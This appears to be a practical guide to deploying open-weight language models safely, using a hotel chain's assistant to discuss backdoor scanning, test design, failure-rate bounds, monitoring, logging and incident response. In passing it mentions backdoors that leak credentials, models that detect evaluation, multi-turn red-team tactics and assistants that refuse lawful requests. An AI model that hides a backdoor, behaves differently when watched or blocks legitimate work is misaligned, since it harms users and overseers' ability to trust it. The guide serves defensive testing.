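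Because the weights are available, researchers can also look for signs of a backdoor inside the model. CSO Online's *Microsoft develops a new scanner to detect hidden backdoors in LLMs* (2026) reports that Microsoft developed a scanner for open-weight models, based on research into triggers and malicious behaviour that training or fine-tuning can leave behind. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft also scans prominent models in its cloud catalogue for malware, backdoors and tampering, but concedes that no scan can detect every malicious action and tells customers to decide which model providers to trust. A suspicious result is a good reason to reject a model, but a clean one is only modest evidence that the model is safe, especially from types of backdoor the scanner's makers didn't anticipate.

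The deployer has more control over what a backdoor could reach. ProjectDiscovery's model could leak credentials only because it had access to them. If the hotel chain's coding agent has no live credentials and can connect only to approved addresses, there is little for a backdoor to expose and few ways to send it out. The same limits protect against prompt injection, so they are useful even if the model has no backdoor.

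### Does it matter which country a model comes from?

Some organisations avoid models from particular countries. Two US House committee chairs criticised American companies' use of Chinese models in a November 2026 report. The Record reported that month that the chairs want to bar those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also warn that removing the models later would take years.

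The publisher's country can matter because a government may be able to pressure a company in its territory, and a customer may find it hard to sue a publisher abroad. A law or contract may also exclude the model, whatever its technical merits. If the hotel chain hosts federal employees under a government contract, it should ask before spending a year building on Qwen whether such a ban would cover its booking assistant.

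However, a publisher's country tells a deployer much less about what the model contains. Cisco (2026) argues that a publisher's location is relevant to jurisdiction and accountability but does not show that its model is technically independent of models from elsewhere. For example, some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models contain weights from Alibaba's Qwen. A purchasing rule based only on the publisher's country would approve those models as American and reject Qwen, even if the concern was a flaw present in both.

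The committees' own warning about renamed derivatives supports Cisco's point, because a ban by country will miss some of the models it targets unless companies also trace where the weights came from. Someone who distrusts Chinese publishers could still reasonably prefer an imperfect ban to none, especially for a defence network, where replacing a model in a crisis might be impossible. That argument is weaker for a hotel's menu translator, which has no access to secret information and which the chain could replace with little disruption.

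Cisco suggests that buyers could require a model bill of materials, a list of the models and data that went into a product, and check it more thoroughly when the risk is higher. Cisco has its own tool for tracing models, so it stands to gain from this advice. Casper and colleagues also discuss cryptographic records that could prove how a model was trained without revealing private data. These records would help most with influence that leaves no obvious trace in the weights, but few deployers can expect to receive one today.

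The hotel chain should therefore record the publisher's country for its lawyers. It should separately record which earlier models its model was derived from, so that its engineers can find out whether a newly reported flaw affects them.

### Testing the finished system

Publishers' tests leave much of this work to deployers. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria for evaluating such models, and most met none.

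A good test includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes a test of 260 requests to profile people, for example by guessing which job candidates are foreign-born, each paired with a lawful version of the same task without the profiling. One Nemotron model declined 8% of the profiling requests before further training and 59% afterwards, while still completing 99.8% of the lawful versions. Even after training, it failed to decline about two in five profiling requests.

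The hotel chain could write similar pairs. The harmful request could be to predict from surnames which guests are likely to cause trouble, and the harmless one to list guests with unpaid bills. If the assistant refuses both, it is blocking legitimate work, which the chain would miss if it tested only the harmful requests.

Tests must use the same settings as the final product. Scale also gave another Nemotron model 500 dangerous prompts and scored the risk from its answers, with lower scores being better. Before any further training, the model scored 25.8 with step-by-step reasoning on and 56.4 with it off. After training, it pointed out a missing fact 86% of the time with reasoning on and 37% with it off. A company that tests with reasoning on and then switches it off to save money can't rely on those test results. Scale sells this kind of training and designed the tests, so the gains from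 training need outside confirmation, but Scale's commercial interest doesn't obviously explain the gap between the two settings.

Long conversations need their own tests. Testers can spread one harmful request over ten messages, return to a refused subject after twenty harmless ones, or ask for a refund after a long complaint. They should make the same request at the start of a conversation and late in it, since a model may follow its rules less reliably as the text grows. The software may also drop the oldest messages to save space, so testers need to confirm that it never drops the system message.

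To test the assistant's tools, the chain should connect it to a copy of the booking system filled with invented guests. Testers then check what happened in that copy as well as what the assistant wrote. The conversation alone would not show that the assistant had declined a refund after its software had already issued one, or confirmed a cancellation that never took place.

Safety tests in languages other than English work best when fluent speakers write the prompts, because prompts translated from English leave out local slang, laws and customs. General safety tests also leave out requests specific to the deployer's domain, such as a hotel guest asking for the room number of an estranged spouse. Staff who already handle such requests are probably the best people to help write the test.

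### What no failures in 300 tests means

The reasoning behind the earlier test of guests' booking details also works in reverse, to find the highest failure rate consistent with passing every test. If a system fails on a share *p* of harmful prompts, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

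> (1 − p)^300 = 0.05
>
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

When the tests find no failures, 3 divided by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit. The table applies the limits to a service that receives 1,000 harmful prompts a day.

| Tests | Failures found | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 16 |
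| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |

Ten failures a day is the plausible upper limit for the hotel chain after 300 tests with no failures, and the actual number may be lower. That figure also assumes 1,000 harmful requests a day, which would take about a million requests in total if harmful ones are as common as in the earlier filter example. A smaller chain with 20,000 requests a day would get about 20 harmful ones, so a 1% failure rate would mean one failure every five days. That might be tolerable if the failure is a rude joke, but not if it is a leaked home address.

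A total of 300 tests can also leave too few for each language or subject. If the chain divides them evenly among six languages, each gets 50, and finding no failures in 50 tests is still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6% in a language such as Swahili. The same applies to subjects such as self-harm and fraud. It makes sense to set the number of tests separately for each language and subject, and to devote most of the testing to the failures that would do the most damage.

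These limits assume that the tests are independent and representative. Three hundred rewordings of ten ideas provide much less information than 300 different requests. Attackers also choose their prompts to find failures, so their success rate can be well above the average for harmful prompts. If the chain fixes a failure and repeats the same test, a pass mostly shows that it fixed that example. It needs new prompts to find out whether the fix works more widely.

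### What monitoring can and cannot do

Tests before launch take place under controlled conditions, and a model can give different answers to the same input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that some models can also detect when someone is evaluating them. This report for NIST, known as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and sorts monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column applies these categories to the hotel chain.

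| Category | NIST's question, in brief | What the chain could track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Results of a fixed nightly test; refund answers that staff correct |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Delays, errors, requests that skipped a filter because it timed out |
| Human factors | Is it clear to people and of high quality? | Guests' complaints; how often staff approve an action without changing it |
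| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Repeated blocked attempts, unusual connections, changed file hashes |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Whether the AI notice appears; whether old logs disappear on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Differences in refusals between languages; a single company can measure little else |

Rao and colleagues offer these categories mainly to organise a young field. They found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but no settled methods or even common terms. Unsolved problems include detecting drift, keeping logs across many machines, and recognising deceptive behaviour. The open questions in NIST (2026) also include how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones, so it gives companies no official schedule.

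Drift is a gradual change in how well a system works. An advantage of self-hosting is that downloaded weights don't change unless someone replaces them, whereas the provider of a closed model may update it. But performance can still drift if the requests change. Suppose the hotel chain opens in Brazil, and its guard model catches 90% of harmful requests in its existing languages but 60% in Portuguese. If the Portuguese share of harmful requests rises from 1% to 15%, overall detection falls from 89.7% to 85.5%.

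The nightly test can show that a software update broke something, but its prompts stay the same, so it would miss a change in what guests ask. The chain also needs to review samples of recent conversations to detect that change.

Finding the harmful requests that a filter misses is much harder than counting those it blocks. In the earlier example, the filter missed 100 harmful requests in a million, or roughly one in 9,900 of those it let through. An employee who read 300 random unflagged requests a week would find about one miss every 33 weeks. They would probably find more by reading requests that scored just below the threshold, but they would not find the harmful ones that the guard model scored far below it.

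User reports can reveal some failures. A button beside each answer should send the conversation's log number to a named team, so that users don't have to describe a technical fault. A user who got help with fraud won't report it, so reports are more useful for finding false promises, offensive answers and unnecessary refusals.

### Keeping logs without creating a new risk

Logging every message could undo some of the privacy the chain gains by running the model itself, because the log would hold passport numbers, health complaints and travel dates in one place.

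The chain can separate its records by purpose. To trace a fault, it needs the time, the model version, the filter scores, the tool calls and the documents the model received. It may need the full text of conversations only for a short period, or only for those a guest has reported. Software can remove card numbers before storing anything. An employee who reviews insults doesn't need to know who wrote them.

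If the chain deletes all text after 30 days and a guest complains after 60, the chain may be unable to establish what the assistant promised. The right retention period depends on how long refund disputes usually last and what the law requires, including the EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems. Cooley recommends documentation, human review and technical checks. The chain should be able to show what it tested and when, even after deleting guests' conversations.

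### Versions, patches and exposed servers

Version pinning means running an exact version until someone deliberately changes it. A deployer should pin the system message, guard model, filter thresholds and template as well as the weights, because changing any of them can affect the assistant's behaviour as much as a new model can. If they all share one version number, staff can match a bad answer to the exact system that produced it.

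Pinning also makes rollback possible. The chain should store the last working version on its own machines, because a host may remove the original download. Rolling back the assistant doesn't reverse its actions, though. If version 12 sent 40 refunds to the wrong guests, restoring version 11 prevents more wrong refunds, but staff still have to recover the money already sent.

The software that runs the model may need an urgent security fix within days, even if the weights stay the same for a year. The chain can keep a short set of tests ready for such fixes, covering access to bookings, refunds, blocked content and message format, and run the full set afterwards. It also needs someone to follow notices from the model's publisher.

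If a model server is exposed to the open internet, a stranger can bypass the filters and use the model at the chain's expense. To prevent theft and tampering, RAND, a US research organisation, recommends isolating the storage that holds a model's weights and regularly scanning the systems that manage them for vulnerabilities. Theft hardly matters for a model that anyone can download, unless the chain has fine-tuned it on confidential records. Tampering is a risk either way, because an intruder who can overwrite the file could swap in a version with a backdoor.

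When something goes wrong, the first step is usually to switch off the assistant's tools, which limits the damage while still letting it answer guests' questions. Staff then save the relevant logs before their scheduled deletion, restore an earlier version if the fault is new, and contact anyone affected. They also add the request that caused the failure, along with several variations, to the tests for the next version. These steps depend on a named person having the authority to act at any hour without waiting for approval.

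### A launch checklist

Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopt open-weight models for cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks. A checklist helps only if each entry requires evidence, since anyone can tick a box marked "tested". If an entry has no evidence, the launch is delayed unless a named manager accepts the risk in writing and sets a date to review it.

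| Check | Evidence required | Too weak on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Written list of users, tasks and risks in all five categories, with someone responsible for each risk | A statement that the product is low-risk |
| File identity | Valid signature and recorded hashes for every file; a missing signature listed as an open risk | The model's name on a download page |
| Ancestry and terms | Every known parent model, its publisher and its licence | The publisher's country, or a label from whoever uploaded the copy |
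| Hidden behaviour | Scan results, and a list of every credential, tool and network address the model can reach | A clean scan or a good safety score |
| Changes to the weights | The same safety tests on the original and on the exact fine-tuned or compressed file | The original's model card |
| Harmful requests | Number of tests, failures and upper limit for each serious risk and language | "No failures found" |
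| Legitimate requests | Share of lawful twins answered properly | A low refusal rate on easy questions |
| Conversations and tools | Transcripts of long tests, with tool records from a copy of the booking system | Single questions put to the bare model |
| Guardrails | Detection and false positive rates on the chain's own traffic; a test with each filter switched off | Rates from the vendor |
| Server | Outside test showing that nobody can reach the model except through the guarded system; dates of recent patches | A network diagram |
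| Logs and privacy | A tester traces one bad answer to its cause; proof that deletion works; list of people with access | A setting that says logging is on |
| Monitoring | Nightly test running, a schedule for reading samples, and a trial report from a guest's screen that reaches staff | A dashboard nobody has to check |
| Incidents and rollback | Timed drill in which the person on duty disables the tools and restores the previous version | A written plan that nobody has tried |
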